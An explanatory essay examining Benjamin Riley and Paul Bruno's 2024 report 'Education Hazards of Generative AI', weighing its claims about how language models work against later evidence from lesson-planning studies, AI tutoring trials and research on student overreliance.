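# "Education Hazards of Generative AI": Benjamin Riley and Paul Bruno's 2024 Report on Chatbots in Schools

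## The report and its claims about how language models work

*Education Hazards of Generative AI*, by Benjamin Riley and Paul Bruno, is a short, free guide to the risks of using chatbots in schools. Riley's organisation, Cognitive Resonance, released it on 7 August 2024, about twenty months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT and brought generative AI (software that produces text, images and other content on request) to the general public. Riley and Bruno (2024) address teachers, principals, district administrators, parents, students and policymakers. They promise "a basic scientific overview" of large language models, or LLMs, and then its implications for classroom practice. An LLM is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Strictly, a chatbot is a product that lets people converse with an LLM, but Riley and Bruno use the two terms interchangeably.

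Riley came to the subject from teacher training. According to *Benjamin Riley*, an interview for the education news site The 74 (Toppo, 2024), Riley spent five years as policy director of the NewSchools Venture Fund, which pays for new models of schooling, and then founded Deans for Impact in 2015 to get deans of education schools to build cognitive science into teacher preparation. Bruno is an education policy scholar at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The report accordingly starts with how people learn and examines how far LLMs resemble them.

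Riley and Bruno call the report an "introductory overview" that is "far from comprehensive", and they grant that LLMs have "promising use cases" in education. When Education Week asked Riley for an example, he named making materials for pupils who are still learning English. The report also warns that companies keep updating LLMs and that the science of how they function is still developing, so some of its claims may be out of date by late 2026.

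### Prediction, training and context

Given some text, an LLM computes how likely each possible next word is, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Training sets a language model's internal numbers before anyone uses it. A procedure compares the model's prediction of the next word with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the numbers to make the right word slightly more likely. "The mitochondrion is the powerhouse of the cell" appears in so many textbooks and jokes that, when a pupil enters everything but the last word, "cell" is far more likely than any other word, though nobody programmed in any facts about biology. If the pupil first writes a story in which Mitochondrion is a dragon who heats a castle, and then enters the same words, "castle" becomes much more likely. The story changes the context, which is the text available to the model during a conversation,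 but leaves the internal numbers the same. When the pupil opens a new conversation, the story is no longer in the context, and "cell" is again the most likely word.

The programmer Simon Willison calls LLMs "stateless functions" because the software works out each reply from the current conversation, and the model itself doesn't change. Willison notes that people find this hard to believe, because a human partner keeps learning during a conversation. Fluency is also no guide to truth, because an LLM produces true and false sentences in the same way and they read equally well. Specialists call the false ones hallucinations.

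### Four questions

Riley and Bruno organized the report under four questions, which Toppo (2024) lists with their answers in *Is AI in schools promising or overhyped?*

Riley and Bruno ask, "Do large-language models learn the way that humans do?" and answer no. LLMs "do not learn from their interactions with students" but from training data, so, Toppo reports, they may not adapt to what a particular student needs. The premise is correct, but the conclusion follows only loosely. When a pupil writes "we haven't done fractions yet," that message becomes part of the context for every later reply in the conversation. A developer can also save notes on the pupil and insert them into the next conversation. *Do Large Language Models reason like us?* found that showing a model a single worked example quickly improved its answers to reasoning problems, which resembles learning even though the effect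 ends with the conversation. The contrast with human learners therefore supports a narrower warning, that a chatbot has no information about a pupil's earlier work unless someone supplies it. Tutoring trials would have to test how well it adapts when it has that information.

Riley and Bruno answer the question "Can large-language models reason?" with "Not like humans", which is discussed further below. They answer no to "Does AI make the content we teach in schools obsolete?", because students build new ideas on what they already know.

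The report's last question is whether LLMs will become smarter than humans, and its answer is "No one knows." Riley later defended this position in Cognitive Resonance's *Reader mailbag*, published the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. He called it "bizarre" that people put dates on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human ability in every area) and asked what those predictions were based on. But he also took a view about the future in the same column, where he called GPT-5 "a giant dud" and described a slowdown in the models' progress.

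The agnostic attitude has held up better than the other. Scott Aaronson (2026), a quantum computing theorist, recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that a dinner companion asked him in November 2026 how many more years AI would need to prove the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson advised against being sure of such things. The next morning, news came that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised form of it. "No one knows" was a sound thing to tell schools in 2024. It supported neither people who promised superhuman tutors nor those who planned on the tools staying as they were.

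### From misunderstanding to misuse

The practical case of the report hangs on an inference that Riley and Bruno state in a couple of sentences. Set out in full, it runs roughly like this:

1. A chatbot is a tool, and any tool suits some jobs and not others.
2. Which jobs a chatbot suits depends on how it works, and it works by predicting text, without learning or reasoning as people do.
3. People who misunderstand how it works will misjudge which jobs it suits.
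4. Many people in education do misunderstand it, and teachers and administrators are using it more and more.
5. Therefore some of them will use chatbots for jobs that chatbots do badly, and their teaching will be ineffective or even harmful.

Riley and Bruno mainly have lesson planning and tutoring in mind. Few people would dispute the premise about tools. In an open letter from the week before the report, *AI is not doomed to fail in education*, Riley (2024) illustrates it with a hammer, which is useful on a nail and harmful on a head.

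The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is open to question. Plenty of people drive well knowing what a car does but not how its engine works. A teacher could likewise learn which tasks a chatbot does well by trying it on them, or by reading the results of trials, without knowing about next-word prediction.

Riley could reasonably reply that a chatbot, unlike a car, has a manner that misleads its users about what it is. He told Education Week on the day of the report's release that the technology "feels superconversational", and that someone who knows how it works will not treat its guidance as sacrosanct (Langreo, 2024, *Don’t Buy the AI Hype, Learning Expert Warns*). That seems right, and it is the best reason for a primer of this kind.

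A little knowledge of the mechanism can also lead people to underestimate LLMs. Someone who has learned only that an LLM is a "next-word prediction engine", Riley's phrase in the same interview, will naturally guess that it cannot do serious mathematics, which was a fair guess in 2024 but is now badly wrong. Riley wrote in the mailbag column that people who attend Cognitive Resonance's workshops become more cautious about the tools once they see how they work, and he counted this as success. Extra caution is useful where the tools are weak but a misjudgement where they are strong, and premise 3 gives a teacher no way to tell which case applies.

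### Whether the models reason

The report's answer, "Not like humans," compares two processes. On the day he published the report, Riley made a much stronger claim about LLMs to Langreo: "It's not thinking. It's not reasoning." A year later, the mailbag column ended with "These tools can't think!" A reader can accept the report's answer and reject Riley's stronger claim. A chess program, for example, chooses its moves very well, though not the way a grandmaster does.

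Experiments on the models of that period mostly favour the weaker claim. *Do Large Language Models reason like us?* tested people and a series of OpenAI models, from early versions of GPT-3 to GPT-4, on new versions of classic reasoning problems. In one of the classics, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The intuitive answer for the price of the ball is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. The oldest models gave no sensible answers, the middle generation tended to make the same intuitive mistake as people, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better than the human participants. The questions that were hardest for people were not always the hardest for the models, which is decent evidence that the models use a different process but no evidence that the process is worse.

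In a 2025 paper summarised by the University of Amsterdam, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and GPT models three kinds of analogy problem (letter sequences, grids of digits and short stories), then altered the problems slightly. People's scores mostly held steady. The models' scores fell when the missing number in a grid moved to a different position, and GPT-4 tended to favour whichever story came first in the list of answers. The alterations matter because a model may solve a familiar puzzle by recalling similar text, and a small change disrupts that recall without changing the reasoning required. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models relied on surface patterns. Their work is particularly relevant to Riley's position because he credits Mitchell's writing with helping to form his mental model of LLMs (Riley, 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*).

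Both sets of results concern models that companies have long since replaced. Five weeks after the report came out, OpenAI released its first model trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Riley told Langreo that an LLM works "purely by statistical correlations between associations of words", but this no longer fully describes how companies build LLMs, because the newer training rewards right answers as well as likely text.

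Open problems in mathematics are a harder test than altered puzzles, because no solution exists for a model to recall. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, describes one that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. They conjectured that if a polynomial of degree *d* in yes-or-no variables stays between 0 and 1 and its value really varies, then at least one variable has an influence on it no smaller than 1 divided by some fixed power of *d*. This implies that, for yes-or-no questions, a quantum computer cannot manage with vastly fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs on most inputs. Some specialists had organised their whole research programmes around the conjecture. In November 2026 a startup, Physical Superintelligence, announced a proof with an influence of at least about 1/*d*⁶, obtained by running its research system on a non-public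 Anthropic model. The proof has been certified by Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal argument. Human experts have also gone through it. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) lays it out in four main steps and connects each to earlier mathematics.

If reasoning means reaching a new conclusion from premises by valid steps, that is reasoning, and Riley's stronger claim is false. The mailbag column also contains a forecast that LLMs would probably never "generate anything interesting of their own accord". People chose the problem and built the system, so the phrase "of their own accord" gives the forecast some defense, but a weak one.

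A defender of the stronger claim could credit the surrounding system instead of the model, and Aaronson admits to not knowing how much the system contributed. But software that manages a model's attempts seems an unlikely source of the mathematical ideas. A defender could also say that real reasoning requires understanding or an inner life, which no proof demonstrates. That may be true, but it would be a claim about minds, and a teacher could not use it to predict whether a model's next worked solution will be correct.

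The claim that language models are "not like humans" has held up. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, on which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Moshkovitz's first impression of the text: "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics." Alpöge's proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract ideas they can explain to one another. By contrast, four people turned the Aaronson–Ambainis proof into a readable exposition within weeks, though they are professional researchers and had help from Anthropic's public models.

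The report's answer is weak because it is consistent with almost any level of performance. A process unlike the human one may be worse than ours, better, or better at proofs but worse at explaining them to a fourteen-year-old. Teachers need to know which is true for each task.

### Hazards that do not depend on the answer

If models reason very well by their own means, the danger of plain error is smaller but still present. Aaronson observes that no AI result with a Lean certificate has so far needed retraction, while several without one have. Schoolwork has no equivalent line-by-line check for, say, a chatbot's account of the causes of the First World War. Pupils are also unlikely to be using an unreleased model inside a purpose-built research system.

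Solving a problem is also a different skill from seeing how someone else has gone wrong with it. Riley's best-known example comes from *Generative AI in Education*, a 2024 essay in Education Next. He gave Khanmigo, the tutoring chatbot of the nonprofit Khan Academy, a problem about a pen and a crayon that cost $2.50 together, with the crayon costing $2 less than the pen. The problem has the same form as the bat-and-ball puzzle, a type on which GPT-4 outdid people. Khanmigo kept hinting that Riley had made a mistake in his algebra, which was correct. A better model would presumably get the algebra right, but Riley's deeper complaint was that Khanmigo had no way to work out what he was thinking. More recent evidence suggests that being good at solving problems does not guarantee that ability. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) tested whether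 LLMs could stand in for novices, using 630 remarks that students had made aloud while working through chemistry problems. The imitations were too coherent, too wordy and too confident. A tutor might do good work without being able to mimic a beginner, but the result does suggest that the models have a poor grasp of what being a beginner is like.

One hazard gets worse as the models improve. Riley told Toppo that generative AI "automates cognition", so that people who use it think less and therefore learn less. That argument applies even to accurate models, and a chatbot that is usually right is a more tempting substitute for effort than one that is usually wrong. *In an AI-dominated world, schools must focus on real intelligence* (Stout, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of a classical school, cites a study of about 27,000 students in China. Their homework scores rose by 18 per cent after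 they took up generative AI, but their scores in exams without it fell by 20 per cent within six months. An, Baumer and colleagues, who teach statistics, computing and related subjects at liberal arts colleges, write in *Generative AI hasn't changed learning* that the tools appear to help experts, but they hold back novices who take answers from them before gaining the knowledge to become experts themselves.

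## Lesson plans, tutoring and feedback: where the report expects chatbots to fail

Riley and Bruno mainly have two tasks in mind, lesson planning and tutoring, and tutoring worries Riley much more. He told Langreo that chatbots were "absolutely not going to be effective" as tutors and might do harm, but he was content for a teacher to ask one for a lesson plan. Trials since then have shown that his prediction about tutoring was too strong. They have also found that most students hardly use the tutors, a problem that has little to do with how LLMs work.

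### Lesson planning

Within weeks of the report's release, 38 per cent of teachers were using AI to plan lessons, according to a nationally representative survey from autumn 2024 described by Education Week (2025).

According to Toppo's summary of the report, Riley and Bruno expect chatbots to produce poor lesson plans partly because developers probably train the models on a lot of online teaching material, much of it poor. A model may also fail to predict which sequence of lessons will build students' knowledge. That worry is reasonable, because the value of a lesson on ratios depends on what the class did the day before, and online lesson plans rarely record that. The risk of "plausible but factually incorrect materials" also increases with the complexity of the topic. Hallucinations are harder to catch on difficult topics because the teacher is less likely to know the answer.

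The premise about online material is sound. *Civic Education in the Age of AI* (Trust, Maloy and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on Teachers Pay Teachers, a marketplace where teachers sell materials to one another, and several of the studies rate those materials as low to moderate in quality. But it also cites a survey in which more than half of history teachers used the site. A teacher who gives up the chatbot may well go back to the same material, so the material's faults are a weak reason for avoiding chatbots in particular.

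Riley and Bruno advise teachers to give the model examples of high-quality content to emulate. If a teacher enters only "Write a lesson plan for The Articles of Confederation and Shays' Rebellion", one of the requests that Trust and colleagues used, the model has only a topic to work from. It will most likely produce the most common kind of plan, with a warm-up question, a presentation, some group work and a closing discussion. The teacher might instead first paste in a lesson on the Boston Tea Party that went well last month, in which pupils read a merchant's letter and a protester's, list what each writer stood to lose, and argue over which account to trust. The teacher might also add that the class knows how the states paid for the Revolutionary War but has never read the Constitution. The model is then much more likely to suggest a paired reading, perhaps a petition from indebted Massachusetts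 farmers and a letter from one of their creditors, and the note about the class makes it likely to start with war debts.

The example supplies a form but no facts about Shays' Rebellion, so the model could still invent the farmers' petition in convincing eighteenth-century prose. Toppo presents the advice as a remedy for both false and dull material, but to prevent false material the teacher would need to paste in the real documents. Khan Academy's *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates* offers some support for this from mathematics. It reports that staff who reviewed a large set of conversations by hand found the tutor was more accurate when it had human-written exercises, steps, hints and solutions to draw on.

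In August 2024, the month the report came out, Trust and colleagues tested what chatbots produce without such help. They asked ten local history teachers what they would type. Most wrote broad requests, and only two said they would ask for a revision. The researchers therefore gave ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Gemini (1.5 Flash) and Copilot two bare requests for each of the 53 standards in Massachusetts's eighth-grade civics curriculum: one for a lesson plan and one for a "highly interactive" lesson plan. Gemini produced nothing for seven standards, including some on elections and protest. The resulting 310 plans contained 2,230 activities.

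The team sorted the activities by Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking skills that runs from remembering up to creating. Remembering accounted for 45 per cent of them, understanding for 21 per cent and applying for 24 per cent. Only 10 per cent required pupils to analyse, evaluate or create. The plans followed much the same outline whether the topic was the three branches of government or political protest. Asking Gemini for a highly interactive lesson cut the share of remembering from 61 to 43 per cent, but it also slightly reduced the share of creating. Of the extension activities Gemini suggested, 55 of 65 reached the upper levels, compared with 58 of 615 in-class activities. The team also checked for multicultural content and found none discernible in 94 per cent of all the activities.

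Trust and colleagues' results are good evidence that the lesson plans were formulaic, but weaker evidence that they were bad. Riley and Bruno hold that students build new ideas on what they already know, and by that standard a civics lesson spent mostly on learning and recalling facts might be a decent one. Trust and colleagues scored the plans for thinking skills and multicultural content, not for errors or for whether one lesson prepared pupils for the next. They also used prompts with little detail, on models that companies have since replaced. Trust and Maloy's later article, *AI-generated lesson plans fall short on inspiring students and promoting critical thinking*, offers a fuller prompt that asks for "hidden histories and untold stories" and for civic engagement activities. Like Riley and Bruno's advice, it tells the model more about what the teacher wants.

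The study also lacks a human comparison, which *Bots and Beginners* (Kessner and Kaka, 2025) provides. Ten social studies teacher educators rated lesson plans written by AI and by trainee teachers, and they preferred the AI's. Trainees are a low standard for comparison, but new teachers also spend the most time on planning.

### Tutoring

Riley and Bruno doubt that chatbots make good tutors because LLMs do not learn from the students they talk to. A human tutor, by contrast, gets quicker at spotting a mistake after seeing it many times.

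But a chatbot can adapt through its context, and developers now put much more there than a pupil's latest message. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* describes telling Khanmigo how well a student has mastered a skill and its prerequisites, and instructing it to offer a review of the prerequisites when needed. The Hechinger Report describes another approach, in which Chung and colleagues paired a chatbot with a separate algorithm for an online programming course. The algorithm chooses the next problem based on how students answer practice questions, how often they revise their code and how good their conversations with the chatbot are.

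Riley also argued that no existing chatbot had anything close to theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person knows, believes or misunderstands. He wrote in Education Next that teachers rely on this ability to infer which misconception a student has or what earlier knowledge the student is drawing on. He added that people seem to develop it by talking and cooperating with one another.

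Riley's evidence was a problem he gave to Khanmigo, in which a pen and a crayon cost $2.50 together and the pen costs $2 more than the crayon. If the pen costs *P* dollars, then *P* + (*P* − 2) = 2.50. Adding 2 to both sides gives 2*P* = 4.50, so the pen costs $2.25 and the crayon 25 cents. Toppo recounts that Khanmigo eventually prompted Riley to rethink whether 2 + 2.5 = 4.5, even though that sum is correct.

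Khanmigo got a sum wrong there and misjudged a student who had got it right. When The 74 asked about errors, Khan Academy replied that Khanmigo now used a calculator for numerical problems. That deals with the arithmetic, but Khan Academy concedes in its post on the change, *Why We’re Deeply Invested in Making AI Better at Math Tutoring*, that Khanmigo sometimes misjudged students' work even when its own calculation was correct. The engineers' fix was to have the model write out, before replying, all the ways the student might have reached the answer. If a pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, the list should include adding the tops and bottoms separately, and Khanmigo can then ask about that step. Khan Academy reports that this significantly improved Khanmigo's maths conversations, though the post gives no figures.

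A list of likely errors is useful for teaching if it is accurate, even if, as Riley could object, it is only predicted text produced without any grasp of the particular pupil. A program trained on vast amounts of text should be good at guessing common errors. Borchers and colleagues found that models' imitations of novices were overly coherent, which suggests that models will do worse with unusual errors.

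### Trials of AI tutors

In the Education Next essay, Riley wrote that there was "zero rigorous evidence" that the tools improved learning at scale. He criticized Bill Gates's April 2023 prediction that AI would be as good a tutor as any human within 18 months. John Bailey was more hopeful in *AI Tutors*, published in the same magazine. He discussed a book by Khan Academy founder Sal Khan and described tutors that would adapt to each student's needs, teach directly, give feedback in real time and let students go at their own pace.

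Several randomised trials have since produced results favourable to AI tutors, and Oreopoulos and Low summarise them in *One Click Away* (2026). Kestin and colleagues had Harvard undergraduates take one physics lesson in a well-designed active-learning class and another with an AI tutor built for the course, in random order. Learning gains, tested immediately afterwards, were roughly twice as large with the tutor. In eleven Ghanaian schools, Henkel and colleagues found that two sessions a week with an AI maths tutor on WhatsApp raised growth in scores by about 0.36 standard deviations, compared with an average of about 0.3 for human tutoring programmes. In five British secondary schools, Google DeepMind's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi had an AI draft a tutor's messages, which an expert vetted before sending. Pupils in those sessions did at least as well as pupils who had a human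 tutor alone.

So "absolutely not going to be effective" was wrong as a general claim. But Oreopoulos and Low point out that these trials were short and measured tutoring that was already under way. Either a person vetted the messages, or the student didn't have to seek out the conversation. The trials don't show what happens when a school simply gives ordinary pupils a chatbot and some time to use it.

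Oreopoulos and Low studied Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Within each school they picked one or two grades at random. Pupils in those grades who were behind in maths spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy exercises, with Khanmigo one click away. Pupils in the other grades kept the usual mix of teacher-led practice and other software. The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and the estimated effect of a full year of active participation was 0.14. This is a respectable result for about $15 per student per year. However, maths software without AI has produced gains of this size for two decades, and Khan Academy's exercises seem to yield about as much per hour without Khanmigo.

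Pupils' limited use of the AI may explain why it added so little. Message logs from the second year show that 96 per cent of pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. About one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy made the tutor open by default in January 2026, with no detectable change in how often pupils wrote.

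A school that buys an AI tutor is paying for conversations, and pupils had few useful ones with Khanmigo. These results don't show that Khanmigo teaches badly when a pupil does talk to it. The comparison was also demanding, because Khan Academy notes that 14 of the 18 schools used other maths software in their control classes.

Khan had reached a similar view by April 2026. In Chalkbeat's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, he says of Khanmigo, "For a lot of students, it was a non-event." He compared it to walking into a class, sitting at the back and waiting for students to ask for help, which most won't do. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, said students "aren't great at asking questions well". A geometry teacher in Indiana who no longer uses Khanmigo in class said students found it frustrating because it sometimes made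 mistakes but wouldn't give them the answer.

Pupils also made little use of an AI tutor for reading. Stanford SCALE's *Study* describes two trials in which about 350 elementary pupils had dedicated time for the tutor and were supposed to log on for at least two half-hour sessions a week. Adding a human tutor to encourage them raised use by only one to four minutes a week, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), and many pupils never logged on.

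Effortful thinking is tiring, and students try to avoid it. In his 2024 interview with Toppo, Riley cited the cognitive scientist Daniel Willingham's remark that our minds "are not built to think". In his view, technologists keep assuming that problem away. He wanted "an impatient teacher who's going to push your thinking", in contrast to the infinitely patient one that the investor Marc Andreessen had praised. That was a good forecast of the trouble with a tutor that waits for questions. It also explains the trouble better than the fact that LLMs do not learn from students, which accounts for hardly any of it.

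Khan Academy has since redesigned its product so that Khanmigo starts up during practice. Khan argues in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that the tutor can now see the problem a student is working on and show where mistakes are likely. The Tennessee trial ended before districts received the new version, so its results do not settle whether the redesign will work.

### Feedback

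Toppo's account of the report covers planning and tutoring but not feedback on students' work. The introduction that Riley and Bruno published with the report does not mention feedback either. Much of their reasoning would still apply to feedback, because useful feedback also depends on working out why a student made a mistake.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a direct test. More than 6,000 middle-school pupils in the same Tennessee district spent a class period on a maths practice program called NUMI. The researchers gave some pupils, chosen at random, a version with an AI tutor. Chalkbeat notes that this tutor popped up without the pupil's prompting, unlike Khanmigo at the time. The researchers also required some pupils, again chosen at random, to get three answers in a row right before moving on.

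In the first exercise, pupils with the AI spent about 1.6 minutes longer on a question and completed about one question fewer, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. A week later, everyone took a short test without AI. Among pupils under the three-in-a-row rule, those who had practised with the AI scored about three percentage points higher on the first type of question they had practised, but no higher on the corresponding type they had not practised. The gain was only marginally significant, so it could be due to chance, but it was roughly as large as the benefit of the practice itself.

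The rule probably matters because a pupil who relies on the AI for one answer still has to solve the next question. Khan Academy had Khanmigo withhold answers out of a similar concern. The Wharton mathematics trial provides some evidence for that concern, since unrestricted access to GPT-4 lowered students' later exam scores.

AI feedback that goes through a person has also shown encouraging results. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which gives human tutors suggestions while they teach. Oreopoulos and Low report that students whose tutors had it were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, with the largest gains among students of the least experienced tutors. Tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. Pardos and Bhandari found that help written by AI produced learning gains comparable to those from help written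 by human tutors, but a person had to check every AI response.

### The uses Riley accepts

Riley accepts AI lesson plans if a teacher checks them. He told Langreo that he had no problem with a teacher asking for a 60-minute plan for Friday, because the teacher has the know-how and experience to decide how much of it to use. But in the interview with Toppo, he was scornful of the same safeguard. He complained that developers admit their models make things up and then say an educator must always double-check: "Well, who has the time?"

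Both remarks can be true of different teachers. Someone who has taught Shays' Rebellion for ten years can check a plan in a few minutes, but a trainee needs longer and will miss more errors. Trainees also have the most to gain from a chatbot's plan, since their own plans came out below the AI's in Kessner and Kaka's comparison.

Riley also accepts using chatbots to translate and to make materials for English learners, but for a different reason. He told Langreo that these are language models and are "pretty good at that". This reason depends little on teachers checking the output, since a teacher who speaks no Somali cannot check a worksheet in Somali. Riley is judging the tool here by how well it does the job. By that standard, a chatbot tutor that did well in trials would also be acceptable, even if it had no theory of mind.

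## Students who let the chatbot do the thinking

A student who asks a chatbot for an essay on the causes of the First World War may get a good essay and still miss the purpose of the assignment, which was to read about the war, decide which causes mattered most and defend the choice. When a teacher asks for a lesson plan, the purpose is to get a good plan. Riley's argument about students' own work depends on this difference.

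### The argument from effort

Riley argues that people learn by thinking hard but avoid it when they can, so they learn less once a chatbot will think for them. Willingham supplied the point about avoidance, and Riley and Bruno acknowledge that he also commented on a draft of the report.

The opening claim needs qualifying, because some effort teaches nothing. A pupil who spends ten minutes hunting for a formula learns little algebra. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review of research, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) note that AI could spare students either this wasted effort or the productive struggle that learning requires. They also describe a well-known finding that worked examples help beginners but can hold back more advanced learners. So a beginner who studies a chatbot's solution line by line might learn more than one who struggles alone. The argument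 is strongest for students who copy the solution without following it, but estimating how many do that requires evidence about their behaviour, not just knowledge of how LLMs work.

### Why school content still matters

Riley and Bruno's third question is whether AI makes school content obsolete. Their answer is no, which follows from the same view of learning. They write that students need "a broad base of knowledge—in their heads—to learn new ideas" and to navigate the world, a statement Cognitive Resonance quotes in its mailbag column. A pupil who can look up every term in a paragraph still has to keep their meanings in mind together to understand it, which is much easier if most of the terms are already familiar.

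Students also need knowledge to judge what a chatbot tells them. Suppose a chatbot writes that the federal army put down Shays' Rebellion. In fact, state militia did, and Boston merchants put up much of the money. A pupil who has learned that Congress could not levy taxes under the Articles of Confederation may wonder who paid the federal soldiers. A pupil who has only heard that chatbots make mistakes has no reason to doubt that claim more than any other. The Learning Agency adds that beginners often don't realise when they might be wrong. This reason for teaching content loses some of its force as models make fewer mistakes, but students will still need knowledge in order to think.

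The report's "No" is less useful to a school deciding which content to keep. One of Riley's readers asked him about Rock Creek School, a private school planned for the Washington area, which wanted algebra students to leave calculation to software once they had found a way to solve a problem. The school called computing by hand "an obsolete skill". Riley replied that children compute by hand to build knowledge, which seems right for a pupil meeting equations for the first time. But schools stopped teaching pupils to use logarithm tables, and few people miss them. New ideas build on old ones in both cases, so a school can't use that principle to decide which skills to drop.

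Hess, in *AI Changes NOTHING About What Students Need to Learn*, takes a harder line than Riley and Bruno. He rejects the view, which he attributes to technologists, politicians and others, that schools should now teach fewer traditional academic subjects and more "soft skills". The argument that students need background knowledge supports him against anyone who would replace history with lessons in collaboration, but it doesn't show that the present curriculum is the right one.

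### The trial Riley cites

When Riley told Langreo that chatbots might harm the students they tutor, his evidence was a trial from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) worked with high-school mathematics students in Turkey. The trial included 839 students, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), and the researchers randomly assigned groups of them to one of three conditions.

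Students in the control group practised with ordinary resources such as their textbook. A second group also had GPT Base, a version of GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but with input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The practice covered about 15 per cent of the curriculum in three grades. Afterwards everyone took an exam without AI.

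*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working paper available when Riley spoke, reports that during practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than a control group without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations, or roughly the distance from the middle of the class to the 42nd percentile. The GPT Tutor group scored almost exactly the same as the control group.

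The GPT Tutor students did far better in practice than students who worked without AI, but no better in the exam, so a teacher who saw only the practice sheets would have overestimated them. PsyPost also reports a large mismatch between how much the students thought they had learned and how they performed.

Riley told Langreo that students in the trial who had ChatGPT learned less than peers without it. That is accurate for GPT Base, but he left out the GPT Tutor result, which the working paper's abstract reports. The omission matters because he was arguing against chatbots as tutors, and GPT Tutor is much closer to a product like Khanmigo. In the trial, GPT Tutor neither helped nor harmed students' exam performance, and some purpose-built tutors have since done better. GPT Base is closer to the ordinary ChatGPT that students can open at home, whatever safeguards their school has bought.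 The trial therefore supports Riley's warning about unsupervised homework more strongly than his warning about tutoring.

There is also some doubt about why GPT Base did harm. Riley called the result "completely predictable" because the tool does the thinking. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students used it as a "crutch", and Alp Sungu, a co-author, told PsyPost that students tend to treat standard AI tools as "an answer machine". But PsyPost also reports that the answers students copied were often flawed. GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had guidance from teachers, so the trial does not show how much of the benefit came from making students think and how much from giving them correct material. If the errors caused much of the harm, a more accurate model would do less harm.

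### Explanations and finished work

The Turkish trial is one of just 20 studies with strong causal evidence that Fesler and colleagues picked from 818 papers. In a November 2026 update from the same project, Stanford's AI Hub for Education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues count 52 such studies among 1,686 papers. Strict selection is useful in this field because peer reviewers have missed serious flaws in research syntheses on AI in education, according to an audit reported in Barshay's *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (2026).

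In Cognitive Resonance's *An Illustrated Guide to Resisting “AI Is Inevitable” in Education*, Riley says the earlier Stanford review shows "the complete lack of empirical research" in support of AI in education. That was an overstatement even then. Fesler and colleagues found no strong study of students in American schools, as Riley emphasises, but they also described a trial in which teachers with ChatGPT spent about 30 per cent less time preparing lessons, with no detectable loss of quality. The updated review includes five studies of students in American schools.

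Walker and colleagues distinguish between students who use AI to produce their work and those who use it to help them learn. The first group mostly does poorly once the AI is gone. Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts.

Researchers gave AI to the students in that study. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines what students do outside experiments, using records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform owned by McGraw Hill, which employs four of the paper's authors. Students can easily paste a problem written in words into a chatbot, but a problem built around a graph takes more trouble. Walker and colleagues report that after ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. In supervised tests, they also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems. If students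 had sped up because they were getting better at text problems, their test results should have improved. Chatbots are therefore a likely cause, though this is an inference.

Using AI for help with learning has a better but uneven record. Walker and colleagues cite nine papers that found immediate gains and four that found no advantage over ordinary materials. Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*, opens an account of the review with "Most AI tools don't help students learn", which is harsher than that tally. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, fits the tally better, reporting that some uses are more promising than others and that almost all come with caveats. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes an AI assistant that reduced college students' engagement and hurt their grades.

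Contractor and Reyes's trial is probably the most informative of the new ones, because it covers both kinds of use. They had 211 American undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it, using either generative AI or traditional resources. The AI group scored higher on a knowledge test straight away and again a week later. Students who mainly used the AI for drafting wrote better essays while they had it, but the improvement disappeared when they later wrote without it. Gains lasted better among students who used it for explanations. However, the students chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted a draft may have cared less about the topic to begin with.

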